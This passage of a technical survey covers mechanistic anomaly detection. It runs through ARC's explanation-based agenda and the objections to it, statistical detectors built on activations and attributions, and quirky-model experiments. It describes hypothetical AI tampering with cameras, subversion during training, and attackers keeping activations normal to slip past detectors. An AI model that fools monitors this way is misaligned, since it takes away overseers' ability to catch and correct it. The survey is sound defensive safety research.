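A false explanation can pass the test. In an example from Redwood, a model has to say whether a logic puzzle has a solution. In hard mode, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20, and abstaining scores 0. The model can't solve the puzzles, so it guesses in easy mode and abstains in hard mode. Suppose someone proposes that it answers correctly in hard mode. The test can then replace a hard-mode puzzle with an easy-mode one that the model happened to guess right. If it does so half the time, the average hard-mode score rises from 0 to 5, because the choice of swaps brings in correct answers.

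An explanation can also omit one component that helps the model and another that hurts it, so the two omissions cancel out. Causal scrubbing is more practical than ARC's approach because anyone with a proposed explanation can run the test, but a good score does not show that the explanation is true.

### Objections to explaining models at all

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its research plan. In a series of posts beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts the chance of the plan's ambitious version working at about 0%. ARC treats explaining a model's behaviour and distinguishing its mechanisms as separate problems, and his objections fall into roughly the same two groups. His objections to explanation in general would also apply to any attempt to use explanations to predict generalisation in advance.

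**Some facts may have no short explanation.** ARC assumes that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The possible exception that most worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

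**An explanation has to take some facts as given.** The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nobody could derive by analysing the network. But if an explanation can assume facts like this, it might also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and could then miss deception.

A researcher who had returned to ARC answered this in 2026 in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC had previously been willing to assume even some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything purely computational and to assume only facts about where the data came from, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple because it takes up a tiny part of the network, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the whole model.

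The search for an explanation could use up its resources on connections the model never learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would look better, so the search might rediscover Newton's theory before it found any deception. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search towards what matters.

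In 2026, ARC replied that it no longer needs to decide which facts about the model to prioritise. It imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation available. The explanation π describes the structure that the model learned in training, and for a network with a trillion parameters it would be about as large as the network. π leaves out unstructured details because the estimator works them out when a question requires them, though a very specific question may need some extra advice. ARC still has to prioritise among facts about the data, where it hopes to learn whatever it takes to predict the model's training performance.

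**Models use external tools.** If a model runs code or searches the internet, its success depends partly on how those tools work. ARC had said that an explanation needs to contain only as much information as the model has. Matolcsi could not see how to reconcile this with explaining the model's actual success, rather than its beliefs about its success. The reply is that the explanation will include learned facts about the environment, for example that a calculator gives accurate results.

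**An explanation based on an agent's goals can cover tampering as well as normal behaviour.** People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Similarly, the cameras will show a diamond because a competent AI has the goal of making them do so, but this explanation holds equally well if the AI tampers with the cameras. The problem gets worse if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. In its reply, ARC accepts that its methods could not guarantee the alignment of an AI built by another AI, and says it would offer the builder the same alignment techniques that it offers human researchers.

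These answers are clearer than what Matolcsi heard at ARC, but according to the reply, they make the plan look much more ambitious. ARC has given up the option of leaving difficult computational facts unexplained. It also hasn't tested whether it can separate facts about the data from the workings of the model, and plans to do so only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher hoped to postpone the question of facts taken as given, but later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid it.

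### Objections to anomaly detection in particular

Matolcsi's remaining objections would apply even if ARC could explain any model perfectly.

He expects frequent false alarms. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own. He doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could cover this and still exclude tampering. His colleagues agreed that such an extreme case would probably set off the detector, but he thought a slightly unfamiliar drill might also set it off. He adds that the disagreement may be meaningless, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher said false alarms were among the objections that worried them most.

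ARC's answer to the nanobots resembles Xu's second sensor, and relies on the idea that half-finished tampering leaves contradictory evidence. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may lose the diamond, but then all the cameras will show an empty vault, whereas deleting half of a tampering AI's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. A detector could therefore look for a subset of the actions that produces a contradiction.

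Matolcsi likes the idea but has four doubts about it:

- Nobody has worked out how to do it using explanations.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of actions, although he thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- An AI that hires people to tamper may leave no half-finished state, because they either do the whole job or none of it.
- If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's defences also produces a contradiction, so the detector would flag an honest AI.

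ARC told him it had no solution to the last of these. It hoped to deal with hired helpers by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. He never understood how that would work, since an honest plan also depends on facts such as constant gravity, and it is unclear what the cameras would show if one deleted those facts.

Like Varma, he doubts that the method would catch a model that turns against its operators, because the model's usual reason for acting could still apply. He adds that such a model may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. The trusted set would then contain examples of the behaviour that the detector is supposed to flag as unusual.

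Matolcsi doesn't think the easier variant, safe distillation, is much easier either. Suppose the slow trusted model plays chess by searching every continuation, and the fast model is a neural network that usually picks the same move. The slow model defines what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of an exhaustive search. The detector would still have to learn what is normal from examples.

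### Stating the problem as a conjecture

Many of these disputes are hard to settle because nobody has stated the claim precisely enough to refute it. Alek Westover has tried to state it mathematically. He points out that ARC's test relies on the unproved conjecture that simple explanations of good behaviour do not also explain bad behaviour. He is not sure this conjecture is true.

Westover has made more progress on a game that ARC devised to study backdoors. An attacker may change a function on a small share of its inputs, and the defender has to recognise a changed input without seeing the original function. Westover gives each possible function a limited blacklist of suspicious inputs. When two functions are almost the same, each input on which they differ must be on at least one of their blacklists.

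His strategy is to let similar functions vote and to blacklist the inputs on which a function disagrees with the majority. He loosely conjectures that a defender should not need to blacklist much more than this. But his counterexample shows that voting alone is not enough. Four functions give the answers 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001 on six inputs and agree on six others. Each function has two neighbours, each of which differs from it on three inputs. On every input at least one neighbour agrees with it, so it is never in the minority if its own vote counts. Voting therefore blacklists nothing, even though neighbouring functions disagree.

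This problem could be solved, but only with a tradeoff. The vote compares only the functions' answers, so it does not help define when two identical answers come from different mechanisms.

### ARC's plan in 2026

ARC has meanwhile put more effort into another use of explanations, low probability estimation, which aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic when this is too rare to measure by sampling. For example, distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. A heuristic argument can give an estimate much faster. If 256 output bits are each 0 half the time and seem unrelated, the estimated chance that they are all 0 is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

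Winer's overview for ARC combines this with the work on explanations in a single plan:

1. Monitor training and identify structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs that the model will receive.
4. Estimate a safety-relevant quantity, such as the probability of catastrophic failure.
5. Train the model to reduce that estimate.

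The estimator must never extrapolate from checked behaviour to unchecked behaviour. Winer illustrates this by estimating the average, over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), of a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose we check 1,000 of these numbers and find 600 values of +1 and 400 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000 = 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a presumed average of 0 and corrects only for the 1,000 checked values, which gives 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. This caution matters if a model may have learned to behave well on exactly the kind of input that people check.

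ARC's Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, an estimator of this kind can do at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random parameters. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, ARC already has an algorithm that extends covariance propagation to relations among three or more quantities and beats sampling. But networks with random parameters have not learned anything, and an estimator for a trained network needs the advice from step 2. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of that type.

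Step 1 also has a practical weakness. ARC wants to watch training because a finished network's structure could, in principle, be hidden so well that no feasible analysis would find it. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company only fine-tuned a model it had trained years earlier. As he understood it, ARC accepted that this could make the plan fail unless the company trained a new model from scratch.

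The plan is a form of prediction in advance, since it produces one estimate for a whole population of inputs before release. It would derive that estimate from the model's structure rather than from experiments with trained models. Unlike a detector, the estimator doesn't have access to the actual input. If a model misbehaves only in 2027, or only when its input contains the factors of one particular huge number, the estimator has to estimate the probability of that input at least as well as the model can. ARC hopes to do this by adding every fact the model learns to the estimator's advice. It is willing to use samples to learn about the inputs themselves, because the outside world has not been trained to deceive the people measuring it.

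The plan also needs a formal definition of a good or bad outcome, whereas anomaly detection was meant to work with only a trusted set and an imperfect measurement, such as a camera image. If the estimator in step 4 relied on the camera image alone, a model that stole the diamond and faked the footage would count as safe. Winer accepts that ARC still has to solve the technical problem of distinguishing a good outcome from one that only looks good, and he names anomaly detection as a possible solution.

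## Detectors built from activations and attributions

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC's proposal needs for a large network. Existing detectors use a weaker test, checking only whether the numbers inside the model look statistically similar to those on trusted data.

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik argues for building such detectors without waiting for a theory. There is no agreed formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, but researchers can still create test cases where they know which inputs are anomalous, and make the tests harder as the detectors improve. He admits that such test cases may all be unrepresentative of realistic ones.

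### The detection pipeline

Many of the experiments use quirky models, which are language models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt names one kind of character, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it names another, such as Bob. Prompts that name Alice are the normal inputs, and prompts that name Bob are the anomalies.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a typical detector for these models. They ran the model on a trusted set of only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of the dataset. From each run they extracted features, a list of numbers that represents the model's computation on the question. Their description of normal was the average of these lists and the way the numbers in them vary together. A new question's score is the distance of its features from this description. In use, the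 detector would flag any question whose score exceeded a threshold.

The test questions came from the hardest quarter, because in practice developers may be able to check only the model's easy answers. The detector should flag Bob's hard questions without flagging Alice's.

A detector's description of normal computation can be much more elaborate than an average. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second language model to reproduce the monitored model's activations on ordinary text. The two models' activations should then match closely on similar text, so a large mismatch suggests that the monitored model is running a computation the second model never learned. Most detectors use simpler descriptions and differ mainly in their features and scoring rules.

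### Activations, probes and sparse features

The simplest features are the activations themselves. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, the residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers at every layer for each position in the text.

Without examples of anomalies, developers can't test which layers are best to monitor. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal from backdoors is strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2. Its detector therefore scores every layer and combines the results. Each score uses the change in activations from one layer to the next rather than the running total.

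Mallen and colleagues used probe outputs instead. A probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. Here, each probe predicts whether the model will call a statement true or false. The feature list contains one prediction per layer, so it is far shorter than the list of activations and shows how the model's answer develops from layer to layer. A good probe should also be unaffected by details irrelevant to the answer, such as the character's name.

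A third kind of feature comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each list of activations from a few items in a large dictionary. These items are called sparse features, and some correspond to recognisable concepts. Erik suggested using them for anomaly detection, partly because it would be an easy way to measure whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Johnston and colleagues tried this, but trained their autoencoders on the original language models, not the quirky versions, so if fine-tuning had created a new internal feature for Bob, the dictionary might not have contained it.

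Two of Johnston and colleagues' other methods don't model normal behaviour. One trains a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and uses its output as the anomaly score. The other inserts "One answer is no" into the prompt, repeats the question and measures how much the model's answer changes. Both require guessing what the anomaly will be like, which mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to avoid.

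### Attribution patching

None of these features shows whether a part of the network affects the answer. Activation patching is one way to test this. Researchers replace one component's output with another value, run the rest of the network as usual and measure how much the answer changes.

Johnston and colleagues wanted to know how patching each attention head would affect the output. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and Mistral 7B, one of the models they studied, has 1,024 of them. Patching each head separately would take over a thousand extra runs per question, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to find how each internal number affects the output. They believe they were the first to use attribution patching for this kind of detection.

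The estimate for one component is

Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

M measures the model's answer, in this case as its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The component's activation is a, and δ is the change that patching would make to it. The gradient ∇ₐM is the rate at which M changes as a changes. In the basic version, patching replaces the head's activation with its average value, so the result estimates how much M would change. The estimates for all the heads in a layer form the feature list.

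Attribution patching assumes that M changes at a constant rate along δ. Suppose that M = a², and that a is 3 on this input and 1 on average. Replacing a with its average changes M from 9 to 1, so the true effect is −8. The gradient at a = 3 is 6 and δ is 1 − 3 = −2, so the estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12, which is 50% larger in magnitude than the true effect.

The errors in real networks can be much larger. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with true patching effects for fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. The estimate for one attention head in GPT-2 was too small by a factor of 4.4, and the head fell from 7th to 27th in the importance ranking. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a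 weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), although the estimates were still useful for finding important parts of a network.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which the method can miss an important component:

- **Cancellation.** A component can affect the answer directly and also through later components. If the two estimated effects have opposite signs, they can cancel out even when the true effects don't.
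- **Saturation.** A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one word barely responds to a small change, so its gradient is close to zero. A large change could still redirect its attention.

Some of these errors do little harm to a detector. If the estimate for a head is always too small by a factor of 4.4, it is too small by the same factor on trusted data, so a score that measures each feature against its usual variation won't change. Errors that vary between inputs do the damage, as does saturation that hides a real difference.

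Zhang and Wang propose a correction that adds the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. In the example above, this adds ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which gives the correct −8. The correction reduced errors in nearly all their tests, but in one case a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Splitting the change into several smaller steps fixed this.

### Scoring one input at a time

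The standard single-input score is the Mahalanobis distance. If x is the feature list for a new input, μ is the average list on trusted data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, the distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

In effect, this measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose two uncorrelated features have an average of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the average, so its distance is √(2²/4) = 1. The point (0, 2) has the same Euclidean distance from the average, but its distance by this measure is √(2²/0.25) = 4, because the second feature rarely varies that much on trusted data.

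The covariance matrix also makes unusual combinations of feature values stand out. Suppose instead that both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that anomalies tend to show up in features that rarely vary, which is a reason to give those features more weight. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) looked for images that an attacker had planted in a training set to create a backdoor, and report that the difference between planted and clean images was commonly hidden in directions with little variation. An earlier defence that looked only at the direction with the most variation failed against most of the attacks they tried.

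Estimating Σ is hard. With 4,096 features, it contains more than eight million variances and covariances. If there are fewer trusted examples than features, some directions will appear not to vary, and the estimated Σ will have no inverse. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses only each feature's variance and ignores correlations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes a version that adds a constant λ to every variance. This makes Σ invertible but reduces the extra weight on directions that vary little. With λ = 1, the distance of (0, 2) in the first example falls from 4 to about 1.8.

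The Mahalanobis distance also relies on normal inputs forming a single cluster around their average. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some trusted examples and 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 on others. The average is 61, so a new input with the value 61 gets a distance of 0, the most normal score possible, even though no trusted example has a value between 4 and 100.

The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a new input only with its nearest trusted neighbours. It works as follows:

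1. Find the k nearest trusted examples.
2. Measure how far the input is from them, on average. (To reduce noise, the distance to a neighbour counts as at least that neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour.)
3. Do the same for each of those neighbours.
4. Compare the input's average distance with theirs.

A score near 1 means the input's region is about as crowded as its neighbours' regions, and a higher score means the input is more isolated than they are. With k = 2, the value 61 in the example scores 2.9. The value 9, which is 5 above the top of the tight group, scores 3.7. The value 145 is also 5 above the top of its group but scores only 1.2, because gaps of that size are normal there. The drawbacks are that the detector has to store the trusted examples and that there is no general rule for how high a score is suspicious.

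Sparse features allow an even simpler score. The detector lists every feature that was ever active on the trusted set, then counts the features active on the new input that are not on the list. If an input activates features 12, 40, 77 and 903, and only 903 was never active on the trusted set, the score is 1. This count would miss an anomaly that combined familiar features in a new way. It would also rise for a harmless question on a new topic.

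### Scoring a batch

The advantage of a batch can be large. Suppose there are 4,096 uncorrelated features, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If Bob's rule shifts the activations by five standard deviations in one direction, it adds only 25 to the squared distance, which is small compared with that standard deviation of 91. The AUROC would be about 0.58, barely better than guessing. A detector that measured only along the shifted direction would separate the shifted inputs from the normal ones almost perfectly.

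A batch of test inputs can reveal this direction. If a tenth of the inputs are anomalies that share the shift, the variance along it rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25, which will be visible in a large enough batch. If only one input in 10,000 is anomalous, the variance rises to 1.0025. Random variation in a batch of 10,000 would hide such a small increase.

The likelihood ratio makes use of this extra information. Johnston and colleagues fit one bell-shaped distribution to the trusted data and another to the test batch, then compare how well each fits a given input. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) shows that, for a distribution of this kind, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Arranged so that a high score means an anomaly, the log of the ratio is therefore

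½(d²_trusted − d²_batch) + constant

For example, two inputs might both be at Mahalanobis distance 4 from the trusted data, so that distance alone would rank them equally. If one belongs to a large group of similar test inputs and is at distance 1.5 from the batch, it scores ½(16 − 2.25) ≈ 6.9, leaving out the constant. If the other is isolated, at distance 3.9 from the batch, it scores only ½(16 − 15.21) ≈ 0.4.

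Johnston and colleagues also tried a mixture model, which starts from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them.

Quantum entropy scoring is a compromise between looking in every direction and looking in only one. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with quantum computers. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, designed it for outliers that look ordinary one by one but distort the data as a group. The version for anomaly detection first rescales the features so that the trusted data has a variance of 1 in every direction, a step known as whitening. Any direction in which the test batch varies by more than 1 is then suspicious. If h is the rescaled feature list for one input and S is the covariance matrix of the rescaled batch, the score is

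τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

I is the identity matrix, ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights Q gives to the directions. The number α controls how much extra weight the score gives to suspicious directions. At α = 0, all directions get equal weight, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of features. When α is very large, effectively only the direction with the largest variance counts.

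For example, suppose the rescaled batch has variances of 1 and 3 in two directions. With α = 4, the weights are e⁰ = 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6. An input at (2, 0) scores 4 × 1/55.6 ≈ 0.07, and one at (0, 2) scores 4 × 54.6/55.6 ≈ 3.9. With α = 0, both would score 2.

The compromise helps when the anomalies are of more than one type. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that used two different trigger pixels on 250 planted images. After they removed the highest-scoring images, 30 planted images remained with α = 4, compared with 69 with α = 0 and 97 when only the top direction counted.

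Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set, so they had to use data that included the planted images to estimate how clean data varies. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that if the estimate simply includes the planted examples, whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the top direction is no more likely to reveal the attack than any other. A trusted set avoids this problem, as long as it is clean.

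Batch scoring helps less when there are many kinds of anomaly. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, points out that Bob has only one unusual way of answering, so a batch contains many examples of the same mechanism. If a model had more anomalous mechanisms than the batch had anomalies, each anomaly could come from a different mechanism, and no direction would build up extra variance. So quirky models may make batch scoring look better than it would be in practice. Anomalies also weren't rare in Johnston and colleagues' test data, which helps batch scoring by supplying more examples of each mechanism.

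Another weakness of batch scores is that they respond to anything common in the test data and missing from the trusted data, whether or not it is harmful. For example, if people start asking a model about a new subject, their questions form a group just as Bob's do.

### How mechanistic are these features?

Activations, probe outputs and sparse features show what information is present in the network. They may correlate with the mechanism behind an answer, but they do not measure what caused it. The activations for a question about a large city may differ from those for a question about a village even if the model answers both in the same way. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses. The Mahalanobis distance does not correct this, because it weights a direction by how little it varies on trusted data, not by how much it affects the answer. Neyman raised this problem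 with basic outlier tests.

A detector that uses sparse features could also miss a difference that attributions would show. EleutherAI suggests that a quirky model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers every time and choose between them at the end. The sparse features could then be nearly the same for both characters, but the causal effects would differ, because changing the part that computes Bob's answer would affect the output only when the prompt names Bob.

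Attribution patching is designed to pick up this difference, which makes it the most mechanistic of these features, but it still falls well short of ARC's proposal. It estimates the effect on a single number, the gap between "Yes" and "No", and it patches one head at a time, so it can miss what several heads do together. As with the other features, the detector then checks whether the pattern of effects is statistically unusual, not whether an explanation accounts for the answer.

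Looking only at attention heads can also miss the relevant part of the network. In a separate test, EleutherAI swapped activations between otherwise identical prompts for Alice and Bob. On several datasets, a connection between MLP blocks in two of the network's last layers seemed to play a large part in switching between the characters. Patching attention heads could not have found this connection, because MLP blocks are a separate part of the network that processes each position in the text on its own. A real detector couldn't use this test, because the test requires known examples of the anomaly.

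There is some evidence that activations and attributions capture different information. Johnston and colleagues measured how closely the performance of different detectors correlated across many combinations of dataset and layer. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features, but only 0.60 with that of an attribution detector. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, sparse features again gave results close to those of raw activations, as did a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the activations into a simple standard distribution.

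Johnston and colleagues found that most detectors based on activations succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. They conclude that these detectors make the same distinctions, but the correlations don't show whether they flag the same inputs. Attribution detectors were worse overall but sometimes did slightly better than chance where activation detectors failed completely. Simply joining the two sets of features did not improve the results.

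Attackers can also evade detectors based on activations. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which attackers kept a model's activations looking normal while it behaved badly, which is why their own method uses influence functions instead.

### Setting a threshold

Mallen and colleagues report only the AUROC, but note that in practice the threshold would depend on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed anomalies.

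The choice is hardest when anomalies are rare. Suppose that a model handles a million inputs, of which ten are anomalous, and that the detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Normal | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

Only about one flag in 1,050 is a real anomaly. Reviewing every flag could still be worthwhile if missing an anomaly is more than about 1,050 times as bad as having to check a flag. Shutting the model down at every flag would not be practical.

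For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 while the detector still caught 95% of anomalies. Setting a threshold that strict directly from trusted scores would take well over 100,000 trusted examples. With 4,000 examples, the strictest threshold the data can support is roughly the highest trusted score. New inputs of the same kind would exceed it about once in 4,000, or 250 times in a million.

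The threshold should also be set using trusted examples that weren't used to fit the description of normal computation. A description fits the examples it was fitted to better than new ones, so their anomaly scores are too low, and so is any threshold based on them. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* avoids this with leave-one-out calibration, which scores each trusted example against a description fitted to all the others.

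Using anomaly scores alongside another monitor can reduce reliance on the threshold. MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes a study that supplemented a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how surprising the text was. This raised the share of unfamiliar failures caught from 39% to 45%.

### Why thresholds drift

A threshold set on trusted data gives the expected false-alarm rate only while normal inputs stay the same. For the earlier feature with a variance of 0.25, a threshold of 1.29 from the average flags 1% of normal inputs if the feature follows a bell curve. If people start asking harder questions and the average moves by 0.5 for harmless reasons, the same threshold flags 5.8% of normal inputs. For the feature with a variance of 4, the same shift would raise the rate only from 1% to 1.2%. The Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to changes in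 directions with low variance, which helps it find anomalies but also makes it more likely to flag harmless changes.

Mallen and colleagues expected this problem in their own set-up, because a threshold based on Alice's easy questions also has to let her hard ones through. EleutherAI later found such a shift in a dataset about whether cities have more than a certain number of inhabitants. In one middle layer, the direction with the most variation separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the direction with the second most variation separated easy questions from hard ones. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may simply track population, since the harder questions were about smaller cities.

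A dataset of science questions had a more extreme shift, which Johnston and colleagues had not intended. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy questions had almost no examples of the model correctly answering "false", so an ordinary correct answer could look like an anomaly.

A detector that counts active sparse features could also mistake harmless inputs for attacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that unfamiliar inputs activate an excess of these features. Its examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and text with ordinary speech-recognition errors.

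This drift can leave the AUROC unchanged. If a change in the inputs raises every score by the same amount, normal and anomalous inputs stay in the same order, but many more normal inputs cross the threshold. Always flagging the top 1% of recent scores would keep the number of flags steady, but developers would then flag 1% of inputs even if none were anomalous, and would miss most anomalies if they became common. It is safer to collect new trusted examples that match the new inputs, though someone must then check that the model is answering the harder questions for the right reasons.

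## Experiments on models trained to answer by two rules

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need to know which of a model's answers came from an unusual mechanism. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model. Quirky models solve this problem because researchers train them to follow two different rules and control which one applies.

### The quirky datasets

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues built twelve datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each question comes with Alice's answer, which is correct, and Bob's, which follows a faulty rule. The faulty rules represent plausible mistakes, so Bob is often right.

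| Dataset | The question | Bob's faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above 0? |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying text? |
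| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a word like "not" or "never"? |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the first name right? |
| Five arithmetic datasets | Is this calculation correct? | Is the result right except that the first digit is one too high? |

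Take 345 + 278, which is 623. Raising the first digit by one gives 723, so that is the total Bob accepts. The model sees a finished sum and has to answer "True" or "False":

| Sum in the prompt | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 345 + 278 = 623 | True | False |
| 345 + 278 = 723 | False | True |
| 345 + 278 = 624 | False | False |

In the last row, both rules give the same answer for different reasons, so nobody could tell them apart from the answers alone.

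Every dataset also has a measure of difficulty. Sums are harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger, and questions about cities are harder when the city is small. For SciQ, Sentiment and NLI, a question counts as hard if a set of other language models did badly on it. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which gave them 96 quirky models.

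### The first results

Mallen and colleagues' detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. This average excludes the Population dataset, where the correct answer to every easy question was "true".

The detector was nearly perfect on most datasets. With one type of probe, for example, it scored 0.997 on Hemisphere, 0.999 on Sentiment and 0.993 on NLI. It scored lower on Capitals (0.85), SciQ (0.83) and Authors (0.78), where the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two characters. The size of the language model made no significant difference.

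Besides flagging Bob's answers, Mallen and colleagues tried to recover the correct ones. They trained probes to read the truth from the activations on Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe identified true statements with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained to copy Bob's answers scored 0.53 and probes trained on correct answers for Alice scored 0.87, so the transferred probes closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

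The activations therefore still contained much of the information about the correct answer when the model gave the faulty one. This fits EleutherAI's suggestion that a quirky model may compute both answers and select one later.

### The name gave the answer away

The figure of 0.94 is seriously flawed because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and none of the anomalous prompts did. As EleutherAI later pointed out, a detector could get a perfect score just by checking for the name. It would not need any information about how the model reached its answer. If a third character, Carol, had answered every question correctly, such a detector would have flagged her prompts as readily as Bob's.

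EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set uses only four of the Alice-like names, and the test set uses the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. The language model is fine-tuned on all 32 names, so it can learn which rule goes with each. All 24 test names are new to the detector, so it can no longer identify the Bob-like ones by their unfamiliarity.

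This made the original method significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B. Extra names didn't improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and often made it much worse. Some of the early success must have come from the name, but the published averages don't show how much, because the later experiments also used prompts with more varied wording.

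The repair may be incomplete. To select a rule, the model has to sort the names into two groups, which probably leaves some trace in its activations. A detector could react to that trace rather than to the faulty rule itself.

Johnston and colleagues' best batch detector had an AUROC on Mistral of 0.926 for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and 0.964 for questions on which they disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.806 and 0.766. The detector could pick out Bob about as well when his answer matched Alice's. A detector of unusual mechanisms should be able to do this, but so could a detector that only recognised Bob-like names. Adding a third group of names that triggered a different, harmless behaviour in the model would help distinguish these two explanations.

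### Results on Mistral and Llama

Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of these detectors on quirky models. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each dataset. The trusted questions were again easy and the test questions hard, and the two sets shared no questions or names. Even a normal test question therefore differed from the trusted ones in name, difficulty and content, and the detector had to ignore these differences.

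The best batch method, quantum entropy scoring on activations, averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, while the best single-input averages were 0.852 and 0.762. On Mistral, however, two other batch methods, the likelihood ratio (0.828) and the mixture model (0.778), did worse on average than several single-input detectors.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. In the table below, the single-input columns give the best result from any detector after combining its scores across layers, and the batch columns give the result for quantum entropy scoring. An asterisk means Llama had not properly learned both rules.

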